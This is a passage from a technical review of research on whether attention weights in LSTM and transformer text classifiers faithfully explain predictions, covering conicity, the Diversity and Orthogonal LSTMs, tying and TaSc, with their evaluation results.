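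The toy example also exaggerates the problem. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the cone in a real LSTM is narrow only compared with the almost perpendicular random vectors of a 256-dimensional space.

High conicity does not always make the weights irrelevant, because the output layer can magnify small differences. If it computed $\sigma(10c_2)$ instead, the first pair of states would give 0.69 before the swap and 0.31 after it, the same as the second pair. Conicity can also change while the output stays the same. Adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts the context vector by that vector whatever the weights are, since they sum to one, and an output layer with a constant term can cancel the shift. Mohankumar and colleagues call high conicity "one of the potential reasons" why attention is not always faithful, which seems about right. Finding out whether lowering it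 helps requires tests that alter the weights.

### Two ways to spread the states out

The Orthogonal LSTM builds the separation into the network. At each step it computes an ordinary hidden state $\hat h_t$, then subtracts the component that lies along the sum of the earlier states:

$$u_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top u_t}{u_t^\top u_t}\,u_t.$$

What remains is at right angles to $u_t$, and so to the mean of the earlier states, which has the same direction.

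In the first toy pair, this leaves (1, 0.1) unchanged and turns (1, −0.1) into about (0.02, −0.20). Swapping the weights now moves the output from 0.70 to 0.57, a much larger change than before. The decision still doesn't reverse, partly because the second state is now only a fifth of its former length. A weight on a short vector has little effect, so equal weights need not mean equal influence, even when the states are at right angles.

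The Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM with a different training objective:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{conicity}(H).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $\lambda$ sets how much the similarity of the hidden states counts. Mohankumar and colleagues used 0.1 for the inference dataset SNLI, 0.2 for question answering on CNN articles, and 0.5 for everything else. Their printed formula leaves out the logarithm, but they describe the term as the log-likelihood. When a task has two texts, such as a passage and a question, the penalty covers only the states that the attention weights apply to. This method is more flexible than the first because training can keep two states similar if that improves the predictions enough.

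Neither method stops the encoder from mixing words. The Orthogonal LSTM changes the hidden state but not the memory cell, which also carries information from one word to the next. The Diversity LSTM can still record "not" in the hidden state at "good", provided that this state differs from the others. Its penalty discourages the encoder from copying the same summary of the text into fifty hidden states, because those states would resemble one another and raise the loss, but putting that summary at one position adds almost nothing to the loss. So there is good reason to expect the weights to be more informative about hidden states, but less reason to expect them to be more informative about words.

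### Accuracy and the use of context

The table gives test accuracy in percent for most of the datasets. The context-free classifier also uses attention, but processes each word without access to its neighbours.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Context-free classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
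| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.55 | 91.03 | 92.15 | 87.68 |
| SNLI inference | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| Quora paraphrases | 78.74 | 78.40 | 78.61 | 77.78 |
| bAbI 1 | 99.10 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 42.00 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| CNN question answering | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

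The Diversity LSTM's accuracy fell in nine of the 14 results and rose in the other five. The relative changes range from −7.7% on CNN to +6.7% on bAbI 3, where accuracy rose from 47.70 to 50.90. On average, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Mohankumar and colleagues describe this as comparable performance, which is fair for most of the datasets but generous for CNN, where accuracy fell by nearly five points despite the smaller $\lambda$. They report a single accuracy for each model, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

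The Orthogonal LSTM's results were more erratic. It lost nearly nine points on CNN and more than five on diabetes, but gained 16 on bAbI 2, where answering requires combining two statements from the story. Forcing each new state to differ from the earlier ones may have helped keep the two statements distinct. Mohankumar and colleagues do not investigate the gain. They ran several of the later tests only on the Diversity LSTM.

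Attention was already known to track importance better when the encoder doesn't mix words, so training for low conicity might have produced clearer weights just by making the LSTM use less context. This may well be what happened on SST, where the context-free classifier equals the Orthogonal LSTM and slightly beats the Diversity LSTM. A developer who wanted clear weights on SST could do without the recurrent network. On IMDb, the ordinary LSTM beats the context-free classifier by 1.2 points, and the Diversity LSTM beats it by only a quarter of a point.

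On other datasets the Diversity LSTM evidently still uses context. It beats the context-free classifier by 5.0 points on Amazon reviews (5.9 for the ordinary LSTM), 6.6 on diabetes (6.9) and 20.8 on CNN (25.7). On 20 Newsgroups and SNLI, its lead is a little more than half the ordinary LSTM's.

Accuracy is only indirect evidence here, because a model could use context less often and still get most of the same answers right. A more direct test would measure how strongly each hidden state responds to words other than its own, before and after the new training. Mohankumar and colleagues also did not run their transparency tests on the context-free classifier. Doing so would have shown how much of the improvement was available without an LSTM.

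### Erasing and shuffling the weights

In the erasure test, Mohankumar and colleagues often had to remove a large fraction of the ordinary LSTM's hidden states before the decision changed, much as Serrano and Smith had found. In the Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs, the decision usually changed after they removed a much smaller fraction.

The results varied by task. Decisions about paraphrases still flipped late because, according to Mohankumar and colleagues, the model has to use the whole of both questions. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM's answers flipped early. It tended to attend to the words that formed the answer, so it couldn't give the answer once those words were erased.

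That last result fits the geometric argument only loosely. The ordinary LSTM's hidden states had a conicity of 0.56 on bAbI 1 and 0.45 on CNN, far above the 0.19 and 0.04 for random vectors, but erasing the highest-weighted states was still enough to change the decision. The effect of the weights depends on how much the states differ and also on whether the output layer uses those differences.

A reduction in copying would explain the earlier flips elsewhere, since the evidence should then sit in fewer hidden states.

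The plots include a random order for comparison, which helps show whether the ranking is good or the model is merely fragile. They do not include a ranking by gradients, the comparison in which Serrano and Smith found that attention did badly, so it is unclear whether attention became the best available ranking of the hidden states or only a better one than before.

The permutation test gave a similar result. Shuffling the weights changed the output of the Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs considerably, while the ordinary LSTM's output barely changed on several datasets. This result follows quite directly from the geometry of the hidden states, so it is a good check that the method works as designed, but weaker evidence that a given heat map is right.

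Altered weights may also be ones that a model would never produce. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) raises this objection to Jain and Wallace's substitute weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. The objection also applies when altering the weights does change a model's output. In an ordinary LSTM, shuffling the weights leaves the context vector close to the original because all the states are close together, but in a Diversity LSTM it can move the vector far from anything the output layer received in training, which may explain some of the change in output.

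Shuffling the weights may also have little effect on ordinary recurrent models because attention adds little to their performance, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found on some datasets. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with equal weights on five datasets, and a BiLSTM's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each. On SNLI, it was 80.4% with equal weights and 80.7% with learned ones, while the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small transformer, fell by ten points with equal weights.

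If the ordinary LSTM doesn't need attention, shuffling its attention weights should have little effect, whatever direction its hidden states point in. Training a Diversity LSTM with equal weights, which Mohankumar and colleagues did not try, would show whether the new objective makes attention necessary. A large drop in accuracy would mean the model had come to depend on attending to the right positions.

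### Attention on the words that suffice

Both of those tests concern hidden states. To find out about words, Mohankumar and colleagues looked for a rationale, a small subset of a text's words that is enough for the model to make the right prediction. They trained a separate network to choose these words, using the reward

$$R = p(y \mid Z) - \beta\,\lVert Z \rVert,$$

where $Z$ is the chosen subset, $p(y \mid Z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label when it receives only those words, and $\beta$ penalises long selections. Accuracy on the rationales was within 5% of accuracy on the full texts. They then added up the attention that each model gave to its own rationale when it processed the full text.

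| Dataset | Attention on rationale, ordinary | Attention on rationale, Diversity | Rationale length, ordinary | Rationale length, Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 35% | 62% | 24% | 18% |
| IMDb | 47% | 76% | 22% | 17% |
| Yelp | 44% | 57% | 17% | 16% |
| Amazon | 35% | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Anaemia | 61% | 74% | 19% | 24% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 83% | 46% | 35% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 63% | 88% | 22% | 17% |
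| Tweets | 28% | 76% | 23% | 31% |

Attention on the rationale rose on all eight classification datasets, from an average of 48% to 70%. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the rationale depends on the classifier's output when it is given only certain words. It suggests that making the hidden states differ more also made the weights correspond more closely to the words, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

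A longer rationale, however, receives more total attention even if the weights are random, so its length has to be taken into account. On SST, in the ordinary model, a word in the rationale received about 1.5 times as much attention as an average word, and in the Diversity LSTM it received 3.6 times as much. On Amazon the ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.7, so the higher total came entirely from longer rationales. For anaemia the ratio stayed at just over 3.

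The reward also depends on the correct label, regardless of the model's prediction. When the model is wrong, the rationale consists of words that would have led it to the right answer, so attention on those words does not explain the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to gold labels applies here. Accuracy is around 90% on most of these datasets, so this affects a minority of texts, but they include the ones a developer would most want explained.

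### Agreement with gradients

Mohankumar and colleagues next compared the attention weights with gradient importance and with integrated gradients. The latter method addresses the problem that a gradient can be close to zero when a model is already very confident, even at a word that made it so. It averages the gradient over $m$ inputs on a straight line from a blank text $b$ to the real one $x$, and multiplies the result by the difference between them:

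$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - b_t) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_t} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right).$$

They report that the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was 64.84% higher in the Diversity LSTM. That figure is the average of the relative changes on each dataset, so datasets that started near zero have a large influence on it. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on bAbI 2, an increase of more than 300%, and from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora paraphrases, an increase of about 200%. The mean correlation over the 14 results rose from about 0.54 to 0.76.

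This is still a clear improvement, and it appears on every dataset except SNLI. There the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for gradients and from 0.38 to 0.26 for integrated gradients, even though conicity had dropped from 0.56 to 0.12. For tweets, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between attention and gradients went up from 0.08 to 0.12, although the correlation had improved. (On Amazon, the correlations with the two kinds of gradient are identical to the second decimal, including their standard deviations, which may be a copying error.)

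In the ordinary LSTM, attention weights tend to agree better with gradients on datasets where conicity is higher. This does not fit the diagnosis well, because agreement should be worst on those datasets if hidden states that point the same way were the main reason for poor agreement. On 20 Newsgroups, conicity is 0.77 and the correlation with gradients is 0.72, while on bAbI 2 they are 0.48 and 0.16. Across the 14 results, conicity and agreement have a positive correlation of about 0.5. The tasks and text lengths differ so much that this proves little, but it means the argument rests on the changes within each dataset.

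The geometric argument mainly predicts how far the output moves when the weights change. Agreement with gradients depends more on whether each word's influence passes through its own position. Penalising hidden states that are copies of the same summary may help with both, which would explain why the correlation with gradients rose after training.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the practice of checking attention against gradients. If gradients are good enough for that check, a developer who wants to know which words mattered could use them instead of attention. Gradients take one backward pass through the network to compute, and they cover the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe a single point along it. They also work on the ordinary LSTM, without retraining and without the five points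 lost on CNN.

Bastings and Filippova assume that the explanation is for a model developer who wants a faithful account of the input words, and they allow that attention may suit other purposes. They also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The length of a gradient measures sensitivity, while integrated gradients estimate saliency, which is how much the actual word contributed. A model can be very sensitive to changes at a position even if the word there made little difference.

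Methods of this sort also often disagree with one another. Neely and colleagues compared five of them, including integrated gradients, on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The average Kendall's τ between the methods was 0.35 for a BiLSTM and 0.09 for DistilBERT. Between attention and these methods, it was 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.16 for DistilBERT, so for DistilBERT, attention agreed with the methods slightly more than they agreed with one another.

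In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues cite the conicity study as an example of research that treats agreement with such methods as evidence of faithfulness, and urge researchers to stop evaluating attention this way. Several rankings of the same words might each capture part of what a model does. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation rather than Kendall's τ, but Neely and colleagues got similar results with both.

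The criticism removes much of the support provided by the correlation figures but does not affect the erasure and rationale results. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for this kind of comparison. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey since extended to include research from 2025, describe the methods for evaluating explanations as still immature.

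Spreading out the hidden states might also make a model easier to explain by any method, not just attention. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) describes using the conicity penalty to reduce disagreement between methods of scoring input words. The penalty was chosen over the Orthogonal LSTM because it was more efficient and more stable in practice, which fits the erratic accuracies in the table above. If the penalty changes the gradients as well as the attention weights, a higher correlation between the two could come from a change in either one.

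### Punctuation and human readers

The ordinary LSTM gave a surprising amount of attention to punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation marks make up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 3.1% in the Diversity LSTM. Their share of attention fell from 23.0% to 3.4% for Quora paraphrases and from 34.0% to 13.8% for Amazon reviews, where punctuation still received a little more attention than equal weights would have given it. Adjectives received more attention on the four sentiment datasets, with an average relative increase of 49%.

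The ordinary LSTM's heat maps, full of highlighted commas, may have described the model correctly even though they look wrong. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states at those positions held a summary of the text, which would justify their large weights. The shift towards adjectives is therefore evidence only that the explanation became more plausible.

They then asked 15 computer science graduates, recruited in-house, to compare the two models' heat maps. They sampled 200 test items from each of four datasets and showed the annotators the text, both heat maps and the predictions. The annotators chose the heat map that explained the prediction better overall, the one that highlighted all the necessary words (completeness), and the one that highlighted only important words (correctness). They could skip an item if they had no clear preference. Three annotators judged each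 item, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM.

| Dataset | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI inference | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| Quora paraphrases | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI 1 | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

The preference was consistent, and nearly unanimous on bAbI 1. On Yelp, the advantage was much larger for correctness than for completeness, as one would expect from a model that stopped highlighting punctuation. The overall preference was smallest on SNLI, the only dataset where agreement with gradients fell.

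The annotators could not observe what the models relied on, so they judged how convincing the heat maps looked, which can be misleading. In one bAbI 1 story, Sandra went to the garden, Daniel went to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. A model that took "garden" from the sentence about Daniel would give the right answer for a bad reason. A faithful heat map would highlight Daniel's sentence, but most people would prefer one that highlighted Sandra's.

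Mohankumar and colleagues also do not report how often the annotators disagreed or how many items they skipped, and the 15 annotators, all computer scientists, may expect different things from a heat map than other readers would. These factors are unlikely to explain preferences as strong as 88% and 99%, but they might explain the 62% preference.

Readers can repeat the experiments with the original code or a second public implementation by Bouwman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducibility study*, who revisited the study for *ReScience C*, a journal for replications of computational research.

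### Whether the diagnosis extends to transformers

Mohankumar and colleagues ended their conference presentation with a plan to extend the analysis to transformers, which appear to have the same problem. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) compares hidden states from ten school mathematics problems with those from ten exam questions on other subjects, about 5,000 pairs in total. The cosine similarities were mostly positive in every model family and size, so most of the states lay in a fairly narrow cone.

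But these pairs come from unrelated texts, while conicity concerns the states within a single text. If the hidden states of unrelated texts resemble one another, nearly all hidden states probably share a large component. This component shifts every weighted average by the same amount, whatever the weights, and later parts of the network can learn to compensate for it. The differences that remain after subtracting it could still be large enough for the weights to matter.

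A transformer head also averages vectors, but these are value vectors, which it computes from the hidden states with a learned matrix. That matrix can shrink or enlarge the component the hidden states share, so their conicity does not determine how similar the value vectors are. The closest equivalent of the 2020 measurement would be the conicity of each head's value vectors within one text. Even low conicity would not guarantee that the head's attention weights strongly affect the output, since other heads may carry the same information and some of it bypasses attention.

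## Tying attention to individual words: two further training methods

The diversity loss from Mohankumar and colleagues pushes the hidden states of a text apart, but hidden states can differ without representing the words at their positions. In the same year, Tutek and Šnajder tried to restore the link between each hidden state and its word, which ordinary classifier training does nothing to preserve. A year later, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the hidden states alone and multiplied each attention weight by a learned score for the word at that position.

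### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

The simplest fix is to put the word back after the encoder has finished. With $x_t$ the embedding at position $t$ and $h_t$ the hidden state, Tutek and Šnajder either join the two vectors end to end or add them:

$$h'_t = [h_t;\, x_t] \qquad \text{or} \qquad h'_t = h_t + x_t.$$

They treat these as baselines. Their main proposal, which they call tying, penalises the distance between the two vectors during training:

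$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The subtraction requires vectors of the same size, so they enlarged the LSTM from 128 to 150 dimensions in each direction, giving 300 in total to match the embedding.

The last method adds a second task. It hides 15% of the words, runs the same encoder over the damaged text, and asks the model to predict what was there:

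$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \eta \sum_{t \in M} \log p(w_t \mid \hat h_t).$$

$M$ is the set of chosen positions, $w_t$ is the original word at position $t$, and $\hat h_t$ is the hidden state computed from the damaged text. The model predicts the word by comparing $\hat h_t$ with the frozen embeddings of the vocabulary, so $\hat h_t$ has to point towards the embedding of $w_t$.

Masked-word prediction is an odd choice for this purpose because the model can recover a hidden word only from its neighbours, so the training rewards some of the mixing of information between words that makes attention hard to interpret. Tutek and Šnajder chose it because earlier work on transformers had found that models trained this way keep more information about their input words.

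### Shuffled weights do more damage after tying

Tutek and Šnajder trained bidirectional LSTMs on the same six classification datasets as Wiegreffe and Pinter. They left the diabetes dataset out of the main results because every change to the weights reduced its F1 to zero. The table gives F1 in percent with additive attention, averaged over five runs, and in brackets the change when they shuffled the trained weights.

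| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Embedding joined on | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

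Tying made the weights matter more on every dataset and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Masked-word prediction was less reliable. It lowered F1 by 2.7 points on the anaemia dataset, and with dot-product attention it made the model slightly less sensitive to shuffling than the ordinary LSTM on SST and IMDb. Tying increased the sensitivity with both kinds of attention.

The largest drops probably exaggerate the effect. When Tutek and Šnajder gave every position in an IMDb review the same weight, the tied model's F1 fell by 56.2 points to about 31. Random guessing would score higher on a dataset with balanced labels, so the model was probably giving most reviews the same label. In a long review, equal weights dilute the few informative words until the average lies close to the decision boundary, where a slight bias toward one label determines nearly every prediction.

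Tutek (2022), in *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, partly avoids this problem by also using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. This score can change with the model's confidence even when the predicted label stays the same. Across three types of recurrent network with one to three layers, the training methods lowered F1 under altered weights by 0.14 on average and raised the Brier score by 0.07. Masked-word prediction again had a weaker effect than the other methods.

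### Why the ordinary weights mattered so little

A rearrangement of the classifier's arithmetic explains the results better than the F1 scores do. Since the attention weights sum to one, the output layer can process each hidden state before the averaging instead of after it:

$$\theta^\top c + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta^\top h_t + b).$$

Each position therefore has its own score, and $\sigma(\theta^\top h_t + b)$ is the probability the model would give if that position had all the attention. If every position has a score of 2, any set of attention weights produces a combined score of 2.

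The ordinary LSTM was close to that situation. In an example from SST, the predicted probability for nearly every word, including words with no sentiment, was about the same as for the full sentence. Tutek and Šnajder averaged the probability of the predicted label over single words in correctly classified texts. With tying, the average fell from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News and from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST. Neutral words then stay near 0.5 and only a few positions can support a confident prediction, so it matters which positions the model attends to.

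This is a more direct diagnosis than conicity, because it counts only the differences that the output layer uses.

They also estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They sorted both sets of vectors into 1,000 clusters and measured how well an embedding's cluster predicts its hidden state's cluster. For the most frequent words on SST, the estimate rose from 2.3 for the ordinary LSTM to 3.7 with masked-word prediction, 4.9 with tying, and 5.1 when they added the embedding to the state.

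Adding the embedding gave the highest estimate on four of the five datasets. But Tutek and Šnajder describe its other results as comparable to those from joining the vectors, and joining made little difference to the shuffling test outside 20 Newsgroups. Keeping the word in the hidden state is evidently not enough, because the encoder can still copy a summary of the text to every position, and the output layer can use that summary and ignore the word. Tying probably works better because it penalises whatever the state holds beyond the word's embedding.

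More layers seem to make the original problem worse. In a small additional experiment on SST, shuffling the attention weights of an ordinary LSTM lowered the score by 5.0 points with one layer and 0.7 with three. With tying, the drops were 18.0 and 13.9 points, respectively. On IMDb, the effect of tying shrank more, from 43.3 points with one layer to 21.3 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive.

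The adversarial test gave weaker evidence. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, Tutek and Šnajder trained adversaries to copy a model's predictions while attending elsewhere. When the model had been trained with masked-word prediction, the adversary had to depart further from the model's predictions to reach the same difference in attention, apart from one outlier on the diabetes dataset. But Tutek and Šnajder were reluctant to conclude much from this, because an adversary that must reproduce a model's mistakes may have to use the same patterns in the data, and a very different set of weights could still be a reasonable explanation.

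None of these tests involves deleting a word to check whether its attention weight predicted the effect. Tutek does check which words receive attention, using a list of 6,800 positive and negative words. The listed words' share of attention rose from 25% in the ordinary models to 38% with tying on SST, and from 26% to 46% on IMDb. Like the Diversity LSTM's shift towards adjectives, this increase is evidence only of plausibility.

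*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* extends tying to DistilBERT. It measured how closely four methods of scoring input words agreed, all based on gradients or similar backward passes. Tying raised the average Pearson correlation on four datasets from between 0.28 and 0.36 to between 0.51 and 0.60, while F1 fell by no more than one point. The conicity penalty made almost no difference on two of the four datasets, so tying seems to suit a transformer better. However, the study did not test DistilBERT's attention weights, and the objections to treating agreement as faithfulness apply here too.

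### A score for each word in the vocabulary

Chrysostomou and Aletras took their idea from bag-of-words classifiers, which give each word in the vocabulary a single weight and ignore word order. Their method, task-scaling (TaSc), adds such a score to the context vector:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_{w_t}\, h_t.$$

The score $s_w$ depends only on the word $w$, so "good" has the same score in every text. The model learns it together with everything else, from the ordinary classification loss. There are three variants. If $x_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, with $d$ numbers in it, then

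$$\text{Lin-TaSc:}\;\; s_w = \sum_{j=1}^{d} u_w x_{w,j}, \qquad \text{Feat-TaSc:}\;\; s_w = \sum_{j=1}^{d} u_{w,j}\, x_{w,j}, \qquad \text{Conv-TaSc:}\;\; s_w = \sum_j \mathrm{conv}(u_w x_w)_j.$$

Lin-TaSc learns one number $u_w$ per word, and Feat-TaSc learns one for each dimension of each word's embedding. Conv-TaSc passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network with 15 channels, which processes each word separately. For the 13,686 words of SST, with 300-dimensional embeddings, Lin-TaSc adds 13,686 parameters, Conv-TaSc about 18,200 and Feat-TaSc 4.1 million.

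Feat-TaSc has more parameters than Lin-TaSc, but because Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the embeddings fixed, both methods end up with one freely adjustable score per word (unless the numbers in an embedding sum to zero). The methods differ in how training reaches the scores, which still matters in practice, since using $u_w$ itself as the score worked less well in early trials.

Suppose a classifier with Lin-TaSc reads "the dull film" and gives half of its attention to "the". All the numbers below are invented.

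| Word | Attention weight | Sum of embedding | $u_w$ | Score $s_w$ | Weight × score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 8% |
| dull | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 75% |
| film | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 17% |

"The" occurs in reviews of every kind, so training has left it with a low score. If the encoder has copied the negative evidence to all three positions and the output layer turns each hidden state into a 2, "the" would contribute 1.0 of the total 2.0 without the scores. With the scores, it would contribute 0.1 of 1.2, and "dull" would contribute 0.9.

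But the attention weight on "the" is still 0.50, and an ordinary heat map would still highlight it. The scaled values are no longer attention weights either, since they don't sum to one and the learned scores can be negative. To get an explanation that includes the scores, Chrysostomou and Aletras multiply each attention weight by its gradient, as Serrano and Smith had done. For a linear output layer with score $z = \theta^\top c$,

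$$\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_t} = \alpha_t\, s_{w_t}\,\theta^\top h_t,$$

which is exactly what position $t$ adds to $z$. This ranking puts "dull" first in the example, while the attention weights alone put "the" first.

### Fewer deletions change the decision

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested five encoders: a bidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional GRU (a simpler gated recurrent network), a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron that processes each word separately, and BERT, a transformer trained in advance on large amounts of text. They used SST, IMDb, AG News, anaemia records, and tweets that may report a drug's side effects. In their erasure tests, they deleted words from the text itself and reran the encoder.

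The table gives the average fraction of words that had to be deleted before the decision flipped. A lower number means the ranking placed the decisive words nearer the top.

| Encoder | Attention alone, ordinary | Attention alone, Lin-TaSc | Attention × gradient, ordinary | Attention × gradient, Lin-TaSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
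| GRU | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Perceptron | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The gains are large for the ranking that includes the gradient and modest for attention alone. In a second test, which deletes only the top-ranked word, attention alone mostly did worse. With additive attention, deleting the word with the highest attention weight flipped 8.4% of decisions in the ordinary models and 7.3% with Lin-TaSc. When words were ranked by attention multiplied by its gradient, Lin-TaSc raised the figure from 11.7% to 14.0%. The formula above explains this difference, since attention alone leaves out the scores that now also help weight each word. TaSc therefore does little for someone who wants to read the attention weights directly.

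Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared their best explanation, attention times gradient with Lin-TaSc, against leave-one-out, integrated gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input. It needed fewer deletions than all three in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, they applied the other three methods to ordinary models, so both the model and the explanation method differ in this comparison.

Their appendix compares the methods more fairly by applying all of them to the Lin-TaSc models. For an LSTM with additive attention on the drug tweets, integrated gradients needed to delete 80% of the words in the ordinary model and 34% in the Lin-TaSc model, almost as few as the 32% for attention times gradient. Most of the advantage on the tweets therefore came from changing the model, which also helped integrated gradients. On AG News, the change did not help integrated gradients, which needed to delete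 30% of the words in the ordinary model and 31% in the Lin-TaSc model. Both figures were still lower than the 38% for attention times gradient with Lin-TaSc.

Perhaps the new models' decisions are easier to flip whichever words are deleted. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not report results for deleting words in random order, which would have helped to rule this out. Leave-one-out offers some evidence against it. On the anaemia records, flipping a GRU's decisions by deleting words in leave-one-out order took 20% of the words in the ordinary model and 46% in the Lin-TaSc model, although attention times gradient needed only 1%.

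Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. With additive attention, Lin-TaSc changed the LSTM's F1 from 0.75 to 0.79 on SST, from 0.89 to 0.88 on IMDb, and from 0.89 to 0.87 on anaemia. In *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, a doctoral thesis that revisits the method, Chrysostomou gives the largest loss as two points. But in the thesis's own results, Feat-TaSc with dot-product attention lowered BERT's F1 on SST by six points, from 0.91 to 0.85.

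Without TaSc, the perceptron's F1 was within two points of the LSTM's on four of the five datasets. When words were removed in order of attention times gradient, its decisions flipped after 17% of them, compared with 20% for an LSTM with Lin-TaSc. On these tasks, a developer could get explanations of about the same quality by leaving out the recurrent network instead of adding Lin-TaSc to it.

### Changing the states or changing the weights

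Tying changes what each hidden state contains, so that a weight on a position is closer to a weight on the word there. TaSc still lets the encoder mix words but reduces the influence of positions whose words are rarely useful. For example, if the encoder copies its summary to every comma, a low score for the comma stops most of that summary from reaching the output.

The TaSc training loss doesn't guarantee a low score, though. An encoder could store its summary at the full stop, which nearly every text contains, and training could give the full stop a high score. The scores Chrysostomou reports suggest this was not the usual result. On IMDb, the words with the most extreme scores included "excellent", "waste" and "perfect".

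The signs of the scores do not match the labels, which Chrysostomou attributes to complex relationships between the words and the classes. A simpler possible explanation is that the sign of a score means nothing by itself, because reversing the signs of both the score and the hidden state leaves their product unchanged.

Even with TaSc, BERT remained the hardest of the five encoders to explain. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, therefore tried a different method for models of this type. They scored words with TextRank, an algorithm that uses each word's links to nearby words, and penalised the model when its last-layer attention differed from those scores. Ranking words by attention alone then required fewer deletions on four of five datasets. On questions about short passages, the fraction of words deleted fell from 0.40 to 0.19, with F1 unchanged at 0.76. On AG News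 it rose from 0.43 to 0.53. TextRank computes scores separately for each text, so a word's score can vary with its surroundings, but the scores do not take into account the label or what the model relied on.

### Negation and word order

A word's meaning for the label can depend on its neighbours, and strong tying makes that impossible to represent. Suppose the penalty worked perfectly and every hidden state equalled its embedding. The attention scores in these classifiers depend only on the hidden states and on learned parameters, so the context vector would be

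$$c = \frac{\sum_t \exp(a(x_t))\, x_t}{\sum_t \exp(a(x_t))},$$

where $a$ is the scoring function. Reordering the words would change nothing.

Such a model could not classify both "not good" and "not bad" correctly. Suppose positive scores favour a positive label, and "good" scores above zero and "bad" below it. Since attention weights are positive, "not good" can come out negative only if "not" has a negative score, but "not bad" can come out positive only if "not" has a positive one. In practice tying is partial, and the hidden state at "bad" can still record the "not" before it if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. The model then classifies the phrase correctly to the extent that its hidden states carry information about other words, which makes its attention weights harder to interpret.

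TaSc does not have this limitation, because the hidden state at "good" can change sign after "not" while the word's score stays the same. However, its explanation can be misleading. If "not" has a low score because it appears in both positive and negative reviews, its own position adds little to the output. The ranking would then show "good" as the reason for a negative label, even though deleting "not" would reverse the decision.

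Chrysostomou gives a partial answer. In a review that calls the food "amazing" and the service "excellent", the words around "amazing" affect its attention weight. The score is meant to reduce that influence while the hidden state keeps the context. This explains how the model can still use context, but not how a reader would know that it had. Neither study of TaSc tests negation or word order separately, and the problem is unlikely to show up on datasets where a perceptron nearly matches an LSTM.

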